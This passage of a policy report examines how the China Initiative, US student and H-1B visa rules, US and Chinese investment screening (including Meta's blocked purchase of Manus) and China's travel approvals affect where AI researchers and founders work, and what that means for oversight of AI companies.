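The pandemic is harder to rule out. China closed its borders in 2020, which would have hurt scientists with collaborators in China more than those with collaborators in Europe. The decline began a year earlier, but one year is weak evidence. Losses were also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. They were larger in fields with more US–China collaboration too, but closed borders would have produced the same pattern.

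Chinese laboratories were also improving quickly, and some may have stopped needing American partners regardless of US policy. Rising Chinese pay is less of a concern for the citation result, because too few scientists moved to change the figures. It is a greater concern for the finding that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely than the comparison group to leave the United States after 2018. Jia and colleagues call the evidence for that finding only suggestive.

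They also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and several others had avoided new projects with China or lost a way to recruit graduate students. None of this shows whether the papers got worse, because some scientists may have become reluctant to cite them.

### The effect on scientists in China

Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018 the first group received about 6 percent fewer citations a year than expected and published about 9 percent fewer papers in top journals. They found new co-authors elsewhere, but these were less accomplished. The study measures output in China, so it can't show whether anyone moved. Its main weakness is that the two groups' results before 2018 needed statistical adjustment to track each other reliably.

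Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss of output among researchers in China who relied on American science. But they defined reliance as citing American papers, which researchers can keep doing without an American partner, and their data end in 2019.

### The security case and the reply

Supporters of the programme were worried about real conduct. Flynn and colleagues, who criticise the programme's effects, acknowledge that many American policies responded to corporate espionage and to China forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. Since 2008 the Chinese government has also offered researchers abroad special payments through its Thousand Talents Plan. A professor with a hidden second job in China may have promised the same work to two governments, and an agency can't judge a conflict of interest that the professor hasn't disclosed.

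There is also some evidence that pressure worked. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by the Australian security think tank ASPI, finds that collaboration between the two countries on critical technologies peaked in 2019, and interprets the later decline as a sign that security policies were having an effect. Aghion and colleagues calculate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021, instead of 60,000, without the break in American collaboration. Someone who sees Chinese science as a military threat could count that shortfall of about 12,000 papers as a success.

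The programme's stated purpose was to stop theft, but Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that it had turned up very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Flynn and colleagues found similar falls in output even among ethnically Chinese researchers who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses.

These studies count lost papers and students but can't count prevented thefts, so they can't settle whether the China Initiative worked as a deterrent. Its supporters can argue that successful deterrence leaves no court cases as evidence. Olsen's decision weakens that argument, because if the department can prosecute spies without a programme named after one country, the name added to the fear without adding any legal power.

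### How far this applies to AI

In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reported that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for China so far that year. It cited a Stanford study, which found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study counts moves from every foreign country and ends before President Trump's second term, so it can't show that his recent policies sped up departures from the United States, as one professor told the magazine. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that the shrinking supply of students "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

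Her point matters most for AI, where much of the leading research now happens in companies. Academics most feared charges over grant applications, which an engineer at OpenAI doesn't submit. A Chinese-born engineer there is more likely to worry about a trade-secrets case or her visa. Fear may also affect company staff differently. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suzan Sim and A-Sung Hong, who found that US–China tension made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. One possible reason is that employees whose visas depend on their jobs can't risk looking uncommitted.

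In the survey by Xie and colleagues, faculty in engineering and computer science, the fields that include AI, were more likely than others to want to avoid federal grants. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision and AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article thanking Trump for sending him home was widely shared on Chinese social media, but it is not evidence of Zhu's reasons, and he may also have been attracted by the job.

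The results on students probably carry over best, because a foreign doctoral student in machine learning goes through the same applications and visas as one in chemistry, and many later join the labs. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the 15 percent fall covers eleven fields, from agriculture to physics, and Flynn and colleagues don't give a separate figure for computing.

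## American visa limits, from the 2020 student ban to the $100,000 work-visa fee

Few researchers face an investigation, but almost every foreign researcher in the United States has needed a visa. Most AI researchers from abroad arrive on a student visa, and many later change to an H-1B. Since 2020 the American government has tightened both. It justified some of the new rules on security grounds and others on grounds of jobs or revenue, and the justification usually determines whom a rule keeps out.

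### Student visas

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research if they have received funding from, or have worked, studied or done research at, an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". Under that strategy, China uses civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates, permanent residents and students in fields that officials consider irrelevant to the strategy are exempt. The proclamation names no universities, so a machine learning student with a first degree from a technical university with defence contracts may not know that the ban covers her until a consular officer refuses her visa. President Biden kept the rule, and it has no end date.

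The 2020 student ban is the visa limit that is most clearly a security control, but its effect on AI is hard to measure. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enrol in American doctoral programmes, but their data end in 2019, before the ban. The conference counts run past 2020, but the pandemic closed borders just as the ban began, so the two effects are hard to separate.

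The second Trump administration restricted many more nationalities. In early April 2025 it revoked the visas of about 1,800 students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges, many without explanation, according to *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the students had taken part in activities against the national interest, but many had no criminal conviction or record of political activity. The administration restored their status on 25 April, but by then some had left the country for fear of detention and could not return to finish their degrees. Students of computer science, data science and other technology subjects brought nine of the 21 lawsuits in which Wang and Turner Lee could identify the student's field, though that may only reflect how many foreign students choose those subjects.

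In May 2025 Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with links to the Communist Party or in critical fields, though Trump said two weeks later that Chinese students were still welcome. A travel ban in June covered students from 12 countries, including Iran. The government also began requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had moved to limit foreign students to four years of study. Half of computing doctorates in the United States take more than 5.7 years, so most doctoral students would have to ask for extra time.

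New foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 17 percent in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education. The figure includes undergraduates and students in every subject, and so many rules changed in the same few months that nobody can attribute the drop to any one of them.

### The $100,000 fee in court

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B, compared with the usual $2,000 to $5,000. It took effect 36 hours later. The fee does not apply to renewals or to foreigners who switch from a student visa without leaving the country, a group that receives many of the new H-1Bs each year (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). An AI lab could therefore hire an Indian graduate of Stanford without paying the $100,000, but would owe it for an equally good Indian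 graduate of a university in Paris.

Raymond adds that few employers have paid the fee. That is poor evidence of how many people it kept out, because an employer who gave up on a candidate in Bangalore, or hired her there, paid nothing.

Judges disagree about whether the president had the power to impose the $100,000 fee. The White House relied on a section of immigration law that lets a president restrict the entry of noncitizens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee*. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington accepted that argument and ruled against the US Chamber of Commerce, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts sided with 20 Democratic state attorneys general and struck the fee down as a tax that Congress never authorised.

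The fee stayed in place for another six weeks. Sorokin paused his own ruling on 12 June so the government could ask for a longer delay, and the appeals court in Boston refused one on 24 July. Four days later the immigration agency confirmed that it would stop collecting the fee, according to Visaserve's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*, a law firm's account of the case. The agency also said it intended to resume if the courts allowed it.

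On 18 September Trump extended the proclamation for a year, with appeals pending against both the Massachusetts and the Washington rulings, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). On 30 September Judge Gilliam in California issued a second order against collecting the fee, and it covers the extension too. According to the Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs, he left the proclamation in place but blocked the agencies' policies for carrying it out, because the agencies had not first asked for public comment or considered alternatives. As of December 2026, the proclamation still stands but employers don't have to pay the fee. That could change quickly if the government wins on appeal.

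### A weighted lottery and more fees

Congress allows 85,000 new H-1B visas a year for most employers, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees. Universities and some non-profit research bodies are exempt from the limit. When companies register more candidates than there are visas, the government holds a lottery. Until 2026, candidates had equal chances, apart from the advantage for advanced degrees.

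Since 27 February 2026 the work-visa draw has favoured better-paid jobs. The government sorts each job offer into one of four wage levels for the occupation and area. Candidates get four entries at the top level, three at the next, two at the one below and one at the lowest, according to the immigration law firm Jackson Hertogs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) said the aim was to direct visas towards higher-skilled and higher-paid workers.

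Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*, from another law firm, reports the first results. Registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600 in a year, or from 4 to about 2.5 per visa. Of the people selected, 71.5 percent held American advanced degrees, up from 57 percent. The weighting is unlikely to be the only cause, because the $100,000 fee was also in force during the spring registration period. Large outsourcing companies, which bring many staff from abroad, cut their registrations by 92 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026).

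A foreign student who finished an American doctorate in machine learning and had a well-paid offer from a lab therefore had better odds of getting an H-1B in 2026 than before. She had fewer competitors and probably had four entries in the lottery, and her employer did not owe the $100,000 fee.

A later proposal would remove part of that advantage. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (August 2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit. It omits the exemption for people already in the country on student visas, so companies would pay for the Stanford graduate as well as the one in Paris. Universities, which are outside the limit, would pay nothing. The department relied on a law about recovering the cost of immigration services and asked for public comment, and so avoided the gap that Judge Gilliam later found in the first fee. Opponents could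 still argue that a charge this large is really a tax.

The department also wants to charge for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work on their student visas for a year, with a two-year extension in science and technology. On 8 October 2026 it proposed fees of $70,000 for the first year and $30,000 for the extension, according to Jackson Hertogs.

### Which rules are about security

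| Rule | Main reason the government gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Security: China's military could benefit from the research | In force, no end date |
| Student visa revocations, April 2025 | National interest | Reversed within the month |
| $100,000 H-1B fee (2025) | American jobs, with security as a further reason | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked collection |
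| Wage-weighted lottery (2026) | Favouring higher skills and pay | In force |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Revenue for the immigration system | Proposed in August 2026 |

The $100,000 fee is the hardest to classify because the administration gave both economic and security reasons for it. Casey, of the Associated Press, reported that the administration announced it as a way to stop foreign workers from taking American jobs, and Trump complained that employers were replacing Americans with cheaper staff. But the proclamation also called abuse of the H-1B a threat to national security, on the grounds that it discourages Americans from careers in science and technology. Judge Howell accepted that Trump saw the problem as "a matter of economic and national security", according to a passage quoted by the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration.

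The $100,000 fee doesn't have much to do with preventing theft, since it is the same for an engineer from Lyon as for one from a Chinese military institute. If it drives AI researchers abroad, their departure is mostly a side effect of a jobs policy, and a government could drop the fee without making any model easier to steal. Dropping Proclamation 10043, the 2020 student ban, would be a harder choice because some of those it excludes may be people security officials have reason to worry about.

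### What companies do when they can't get a visa

The best estimate of how companies respond comes from Britta Glennon's study of earlier H-1B shortages, which compares lottery winners and losers. In the published version of her paper, the average is about 0.4 foreign jobs for each unfilled H-1B position, slightly above the 0.3 in the earlier summary. The figure is close to one among the most international companies.

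If a typical multinational in her study lost 100 candidates in the lottery, it would add about 40 people at its foreign offices. A company with large offices on several continents would add nearly 100. The growth came from both existing offices and new ones.

India, China and Canada gained most. Many of the engineers whom American companies wanted to bring over already lived in India and China, so companies could hire them there. Canada is close to American headquarters and admits skilled workers more easily than the United States does, so companies could move engineers to Vancouver.

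When work moves abroad in this way, the US government loses its say over where the engineers live and some of the tax on their salaries, but the parent company remains under American law. Its headquarters, its bank accounts and usually most of its computers stay in the United States. A California court can order it to hand over records from Bangalore, and export controls apply to what it sends there.

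Counting jobs therefore overstates the effect on safety capacity. If Google moved a model-testing team from Mountain View to Toronto, the team could keep its access to the models, subject to export rules, and the American government could still regulate the company. Canada would gain skilled people and some legal power over the local office. The risk is greater if a team member later leaves for a Canadian start-up or a Chinese lab and no longer works under American rules. Glennon's study counts jobs at the companies' own offices, so it provides little evidence about these later departures.

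Small companies have fewer options because they can't easily open a foreign office for one worker who can't get a visa. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner followed start-ups through the H-1B lotteries of 2014 to 2018 and found that those that lost were less likely to raise more venture capital, go public or be sold.

It's too early to say whether the 2025 fee has had the same effect. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, and other large H-1B users have moved to expand in India, and links this to changes in how the government screens and processes visa applicants. But American technology companies were growing in India long before the fee, and Glennon needed a comparison group to separate the effect of visa limits from existing growth. The weighted lottery will make her method harder to repeat, because companies that lose will now tend to be the ones that pay less. Researchers could still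 compare winners and losers at the same wage level, where selection is random.

### Scientists who left and scientists who expected to

The newest count of actual departures covers physicists. The American Institute of Physics contacts new doctorate holders the winter after they graduate and records where they live. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 16 percent of non-citizens who graduated in 2023–24 had left the United States by the following winter. For 2024–25 graduates the share was 29 percent, the largest one-year rise in three decades of records.

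The institute didn't ask people why they had left, so the survey alone can't establish Mulvey's claim that changes in science funding and visa policy "certainly" influenced the figure, though they probably did. The rate for non-citizens has always varied a good deal, and Dan Gross, a business professor at Duke University, told Zhang that in some earlier years it was nearly as high. He wants another year or two of data. Some of the graduates may also be abroad for a two-year research post and then come back.

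American citizens are a useful comparison because they faced the same funding cuts but needed no visa. Their rate rose from about 9 to 12 percent. If the rate for foreigners had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 16 to about 21 percent, which leaves around 8 points for causes that affect only foreigners. These include visa rules, a more hostile political climate and better offers at home. The split is rough because the same funding cuts may push out more foreigners, who can go home more easily than Americans can emigrate.

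The citizens' rate had already risen from 5 to 9 percent a year earlier, among people the institute contacted in the winter when Trump took office, so he can't have caused much of the increase.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed young biomedical scientists in American laboratories for their NBER working paper *Before the Exodus?* (2026). According to Zhang, the share who expected to leave the country rose from 7 percent in October 2024 to 28 percent in March 2025. Mulvey reports that the share likely to stay fell by 15.8 percent among citizens and by 30.8 percent among foreigners.

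March 2025 came before the mass revocation of student visas and six months before the $100,000 fee, so neither can explain the jump. But the administration had started to cut research grants. Citizens also became more likely to plan to leave, which suggests that money was a large part of the cause.

Researchers who expect to leave may end up staying, because they still have to find a job abroad and perhaps persuade a partner to move. Xie and colleagues found that 61 percent of scientists of Chinese origin had thought about leaving, but very few went. The physics figures describe actual moves and the biomedical figures describe expectations, so the similar percentages, 29 and 28, are a coincidence and don't confirm each other.

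Only one of these studies, a survey of 1,000 researchers with NIH grants, had separate questions about funding and immigration rules. The news site STAT published it in May 2026. ITIF reports that 13 percent said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of changes in NIH funding, and that 14 percent said immigration policy had forced scientists or students to turn down offers from NIH-supported laboratories.

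The two figures are nearly equal, but the first concerns people who left and the second people who never came. Both count laboratories with at least one such case, so a group that lost one technician counts as much as a group that lost half its staff. The answers come from laboratory heads, who may not know why someone declined.

Zhang reports that more than 40 percent of American doctoral programmes in physics and astronomy told the institute they had received fewer foreign applications in 2026 and had also made fewer offers to foreigners. A department that has lost grants can't pay as many students, so a fall in foreign enrolment can't be used to measure the effect of visa policy.

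### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to recruit people unsettled by American policy. They publish their planned spending more readily than the number of people who have come.

| Place | What it offers | What the available figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A C$1.7 billion talent scheme, from December 2025 | Nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities came in 2017–2021, before the scheme |
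| European Union | A package of about $565 million, from May 2025, with national schemes beside it | Dozens of researchers moving to France |
| United Kingdom | A fund of about $40 million, and a visa for graduates of leading universities | Spending, but no total for arrivals |
| China | The K visa, without a job offer, from October 2025 | No total for arrivals |

The spending figures and the French figure come from news headlines collected in AAU's *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States*, a list kept by an association of research universities. The information on Canadian arrivals comes from Wang and Turner Lee.

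The best evidence of demand for an alternative to the United States comes from Canada. In July 2023 it offered 10,000 work permits to people who held American H-1B visas, and it received enough applications to close the scheme within two days. These applicants had already got into the United States, and they applied two years before the $100,000 fee. One reason is that Indian and Chinese employees face very long waits for American permanent residence. Wang and Turner Lee cite an estimate that 400,000 Indians who have applied for it will probably not receive it in their lifetimes. Applying to the Canadian scheme cost little, though, and many applicants may have wanted the permit as insurance.

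Europe struggles to compete with American AI jobs, which typically pay 30 to 70 percent more than equivalent European ones. A research grant doesn't close that gap for someone with an offer from OpenAI, but it is more attractive to academics who have lost their American funding. Applications from researchers in the United States to the European Research Council's early-career grants have nearly tripled in recent years, and Aix-Marseille University received almost 300 applications for its refuge scheme.

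Britain's visa for graduates of leading universities covers about 20 American ones, according to Wang and Turner Lee. It would suit someone with a new master's degree in machine learning who can't get an H-1B. The UK AI Security Institute also recruits from abroad, but only for a few specialised jobs.

China's K visa is the most direct response to American limits, but it has the least evidence behind it. The count of 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for each American-trained one in China can't be used to judge the visa, because most of the authors counted had submitted their papers several months before it existed. Chinese citizens don't need the visa, so it would have played no part even if thousands of Chinese researchers had returned from California.

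### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of the departure figures above covers AI researchers, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger effects in AI. Grant cuts should matter less there, because a new machine learning PhD can go straight to a company, while a physicist or biologist often depends on federal grants until well into their thirties. Funding probably explains a good part of the departures in physics and biomedicine, so applying the 29 percent to AI would be a mistake.

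Visa rules for entry-level people should matter more. International students make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to Wang and Turner Lee, and 42 percent of the leading American AI companies had a founder who came as a student. In recent work on AI scientists, Glennon and Caroline Fry found that many immigrants with doctorates at top American AI companies also came through universities rather than being hired directly from abroad.

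That finding suggests the $100,000 fee has harmed frontier labs less than the publicity implied, because it exempts people on student visas. Labs can also afford it more easily than most employers. For a well-known researcher, they can apply for an O-1 instead of an H-1B. The O-1 is a visa for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit.

Student limits and the newer proposals are a different matter. Newcomers account for most of the change in the American share of top AI authors, and many of them would have had to enter as students. Zhang reports that 82 percent of the foreign physics and astronomy doctorate holders who stayed in the United States in 2023 and 2024 first worked under Optional Practical Training. People with AI doctorates follow much the same route to a lab.

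If the government adopts both proposals as written, keeping one foreign graduate could cost about $203,000: $70,000 for the first year of work, $30,000 for the extension and $103,265 for the H-1B. Google could pay that for a researcher it wanted, but a ten-person start-up that tests other companies' models for dangerous behaviour probably could not.

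## Manus and the screening of investment by Washington and Beijing

A start-up that can't get visas for its engineers can set up in another country, but it still needs investors, and Washington and Beijing both screen inbound and outbound investment. Manus, a start-up founded in China, had trouble with both governments within a year. Its staff were building an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, so the case is evidence about AI engineers and founders, not safety researchers.

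### The American rules

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. The president can block a deal or make the buyer sell years after it has closed. In 2020 a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr because the committee had objected to a purchase that began four years earlier.

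The US began screening American investment abroad much more recently. President Biden ordered it in 2023, and the Treasury's rules have been in effect since January 2025, according to the law firm Charltons' guide *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). The rules cover investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. In AI, they ban Americans from investing in a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, or that builds AI for armies, spy agencies or mass surveillance. Investors must notify the Treasury if they invest in a company that trains a model with more than 10²³ calculations. Congress put the programme into the annual defence act in December 2025, so a later president can't end it alone.

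For a start-up thinking of moving, the definition of a Chinese company matters most. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens without American citizenship or permanent residence own at least half of it. A start-up that moves its headquarters to Singapore therefore still counts as Chinese if its Chinese founders own most of the shares.

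### The Chinese rules

An office under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reviews foreign investment for security risks. Its rules cover investments foreigners make directly or indirectly in China. China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission.

Chinese ministries have long reviewed the country's investment abroad under their own rules. On 1 July 2026, a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect that ranks above those rules. It covers people living in China as well as companies, and it allows officials to review the later sale of a foreign business as well as the original investment.

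Article 13 of the regulation bears most directly on researchers. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, investors may not use staff postings, overseas work assignments, remote technical guidance or training abroad to transfer technology that China prohibits from export. If the technology is restricted, they need permission first. Unlike the American deemed export rule, which concerns foreigners who see the technology, the Chinese rule covers a Chinese engineer who takes her know-how to Singapore.

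Article 13 applies only to technology in the export catalogue, so many AI engineers could still take a foreign posting without a licence, but a company has to work out whether its technology is listed. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can access model parameters or research systems in China.

The fines are modest. According to Charltons, the maximum is 10 per mille (1 percent) of the investment, or $20 million on a $2 billion deal. Xie and colleagues give 10 percent, probably a slip for 10 per mille. An order to undo the investment, or a ban on investing abroad for one to three years, would cost most companies far more.

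The NDRC tightened the rules further in October by revising its own measures, and investors must now report foreign demands to hand over technology or sell stakes, according to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026). China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026) reports wider filing and approval duties for Chinese investors from 1 December, as well as a Chinese proposal for new export curbs on AI technology.

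### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in Beijing in April 2022. The company registered a Singapore company in August 2023 under a Cayman Islands parent, according to *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Part of its legal structure was therefore outside China almost two years before its core staff moved abroad. The staff built the product in Beijing and Wuhan, according to International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

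Manus launched in March 2025. That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million. In May the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under the new outbound rules. Manus could fairly argue that the deal didn't, because the company built its agent on other companies' models, while the AI rules mainly concern companies that develop their own. The investment went ahead, but any future American investor could expect the same question.

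By 18 June a co-founder, Zhang Tao, had told a conference that the company had its headquarters in Singapore and offices in Tokyo and California (Han, 2025, *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*). In July the company began laying off staff in China.

Manus is usually reported to have had about 120 employees in China and to have moved more than 40 core technical staff. Han takes the 120 to include those who moved, which leaves about 80 without jobs. In zhangxinyue's original report, 120 could also be the number still in China after the transfer. So between 80 and 120 people were left behind, and between a quarter and a third of the China staff moved. Nobody has published what happened to the others, though most probably looked for work in China.

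A former employee told a Chinese news site that Manus was unlikely to keep any office in China. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, according to Sacra, a private research firm. If about 40 of them had come from China, most of the other 60 or so were hired elsewhere. Manus was advertising jobs for AI engineers in Singapore at up to S$16,000 a month.

### Meta's purchase and the exit bans

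Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for about $2 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. Most of Manus's employees were in Singapore by then.

On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, reported that officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings in March and then barred them from leaving the country. An exit ban is stricter than the travel approval that China requires of some staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba. Former Manus employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office without their founders.

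On 27 April the NDRC's foreign investment office told the parties to withdraw from the acquisition. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes a one-line statement that also prohibited foreign investment in Manus. The statement gave no detailed legal reasoning, although the buyer was American, the company was Singaporean and the review rules concern investment inside China.

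The law firm O'Melveny notes that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity. It infers that a Chinese start-up cannot escape review by changing its registered address if its technology, founders or research came from China. Caixin's digest of lawyers' comments points to the technology-export catalogue as another possible basis. One lawyer thought moving code to Singapore could have brought Manus under the catalogue, even though the company had no large model of its own.

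### Where the team is now

Meta cut off Manus staff from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). That month, Manus's early investors, including Tencent and the Chinese venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

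Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founding team would continue to lead it. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million. The Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. The company's annualised revenue had grown from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June.

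The last firm evidence of the core team's location is from the separation, when the team was still working in Singapore. The September announcement gives no location, and neither it nor the October report on the funding mentions whether Xiao and Ji may leave China again. The team is most likely still in Singapore, with two founders in Beijing, but some staff could have returned to China since June, and returns would be more likely if the joint venture goes ahead.

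### How much the screening explains

American investment screening was probably not the main reason Manus left China, so it is only partly right that the screening gave the company a reason to leave and Beijing then punished it for leaving. Benchmark invested before the move. Moving would also not have satisfied the Treasury if Chinese citizens still owned half the company, though Manus has not published its founders' shares.

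Other American restrictions mattered at least as much. A person close to the company told zhangxinyue that it couldn't get advanced Nvidia chips, which are subject to export controls. Investors thought Manus had to move to keep working with ChatGPT and Claude, which American labs don't offer in China. Manus needed access to other companies' models because its agent was built on them. An analyst quoted in the same report thought agent companies were more exposed to these restrictions than companies that develop models.

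Beijing seems to have reacted more to the sale of Manus than to its move abroad. Manus left openly in the summer of 2025, and Chinese authorities took no known action against it until Meta bought it. The commerce ministry responded publicly within two weeks of the sale. In April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing was considering requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot AI and ByteDance had received warnings. Neither of those companies had moved abroad, so the common concern seems to be American money and ownership.

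The State Council's regulation appeared five weeks after the order, but officials had been drafting it for more than a year, since before Manus moved its staff. Geopolitechs points out that neither the text nor the official notes mention the case. The case may still have affected the final wording, and the article on posting engineers abroad would cover much of what Manus did if its technology was on the export list.

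Commentators disagree about what founders will do next. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, said founders know after this case that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Fortune suggests they may set up in Singapore or the United States from the beginning, since a Chinese company gives up American funding and chips, while a company that moves later invites scrutiny from Beijing. If Fortune is right, the order will make AI founders leave earlier, before they have anything for officials to review, but it is too early to tell.

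### Other start-ups that moved

Several other Chinese-founded AI companies have gone abroad. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors, including IDG Capital, to sell their stakes to American ones. Tabcut raised $5.6 million after moving to Singapore. zhangxinyue also lists WIZ.AI in Singapore and MainFunc in the United States. Chinese founders run both companies from abroad, but it isn't clear that either moved.

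Fintech News Singapore (2026) calls Manus part of a broader trend of Chinese AI start-ups moving abroad. The evidence for the trend is a handful of named companies, and there seems to be no reliable public count of the companies that have moved or the staff who went with them. HeyGen left before the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025, so those rules can't explain its departure, although its founders may have anticipated them.

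A useful count would also need a comparison group. Chinese games and shopping companies open Singapore offices to reach foreign customers, and AI start-ups have the same reason to do so. If AI companies moved there more often than these other companies after January 2025, that would be some evidence that the American rules pushed them.

### Who can oversee a company that has moved

In early 2025 Manus had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, a company in Singapore and its engineers in China. The Singapore address gave regulators there little practical power. They could have asked the local company for documents, but they would have needed Chinese help to question the engineers or inspect their computers.

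After Manus moved to Singapore, the company and most of its staff were under Singapore's jurisdiction, but Beijing still managed to undo its completed sale to Meta. Beijing could do this partly because Xiao and Ji had gone back there when officials called them. Meta also had reason to comply, since it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

Citizenship may matter more under the new regulation. In *当对外投资监管延伸至个人*, a Han Kun article on how the outbound rules reach individuals, 于, 解 and 黄 (2026) warn that many Chinese in Singapore still hold Chinese passports and keep ties to China. Their companies there could fall under the regulation even if the owners settled in Singapore years ago. How widely it applies will depend on the detailed rules for individuals.

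Beijing used its power to decide who could own Manus, and its order did not address whether the agent was safe. The transfer back may have made safety slightly harder to check, because under Meta the staff had worked for an American parent with its own testers. The separation also involved deleting data that some users had generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Users could back up their data, but the company might no longer have the records needed to investigate misuse of the agent in the spring of 2026.

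The companies whose models Manus uses, such as Anthropic, also have some control over it, because they can monitor what customers do with their models and cut off those who misuse them. If Manus became a Chinese joint venture and lost access to those models, it could switch to Chinese models run on its own computers, and no outside supplier would see how people used the agent. Manus has not announced such a switch.

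The consequences would be larger for a company that trains frontier models and keeps the weights private. Suppose such a Chinese lab registered its headquarters in Singapore but left its researchers and computers in Hangzhou. Singapore could regulate the company, but if the model were on China's export list, letting a Singaporean evaluator test the weights could require a licence from Beijing. If the researchers moved and the weights stayed, the team would know how to test the model but might need the same licence to access the weights.

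## China's travel approval for AI researchers

Chinese officials barred the founders of Manus from leaving the country while investigating one deal. Other AI staff now reportedly need permission to travel simply because their work is important. The government has published only one of the rules, and most of what is known about the others comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The rules affect founders, executives and senior researchers at AI and chip companies, but none of the reports gives a separate figure for safety researchers.

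### From advice to approval

In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province advised leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, but did not ban them from going. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes worries that the travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

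DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports in March 2025, about two months after R1's release. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the justification was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes present the practice as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, so it is hard to tell who made the decision.

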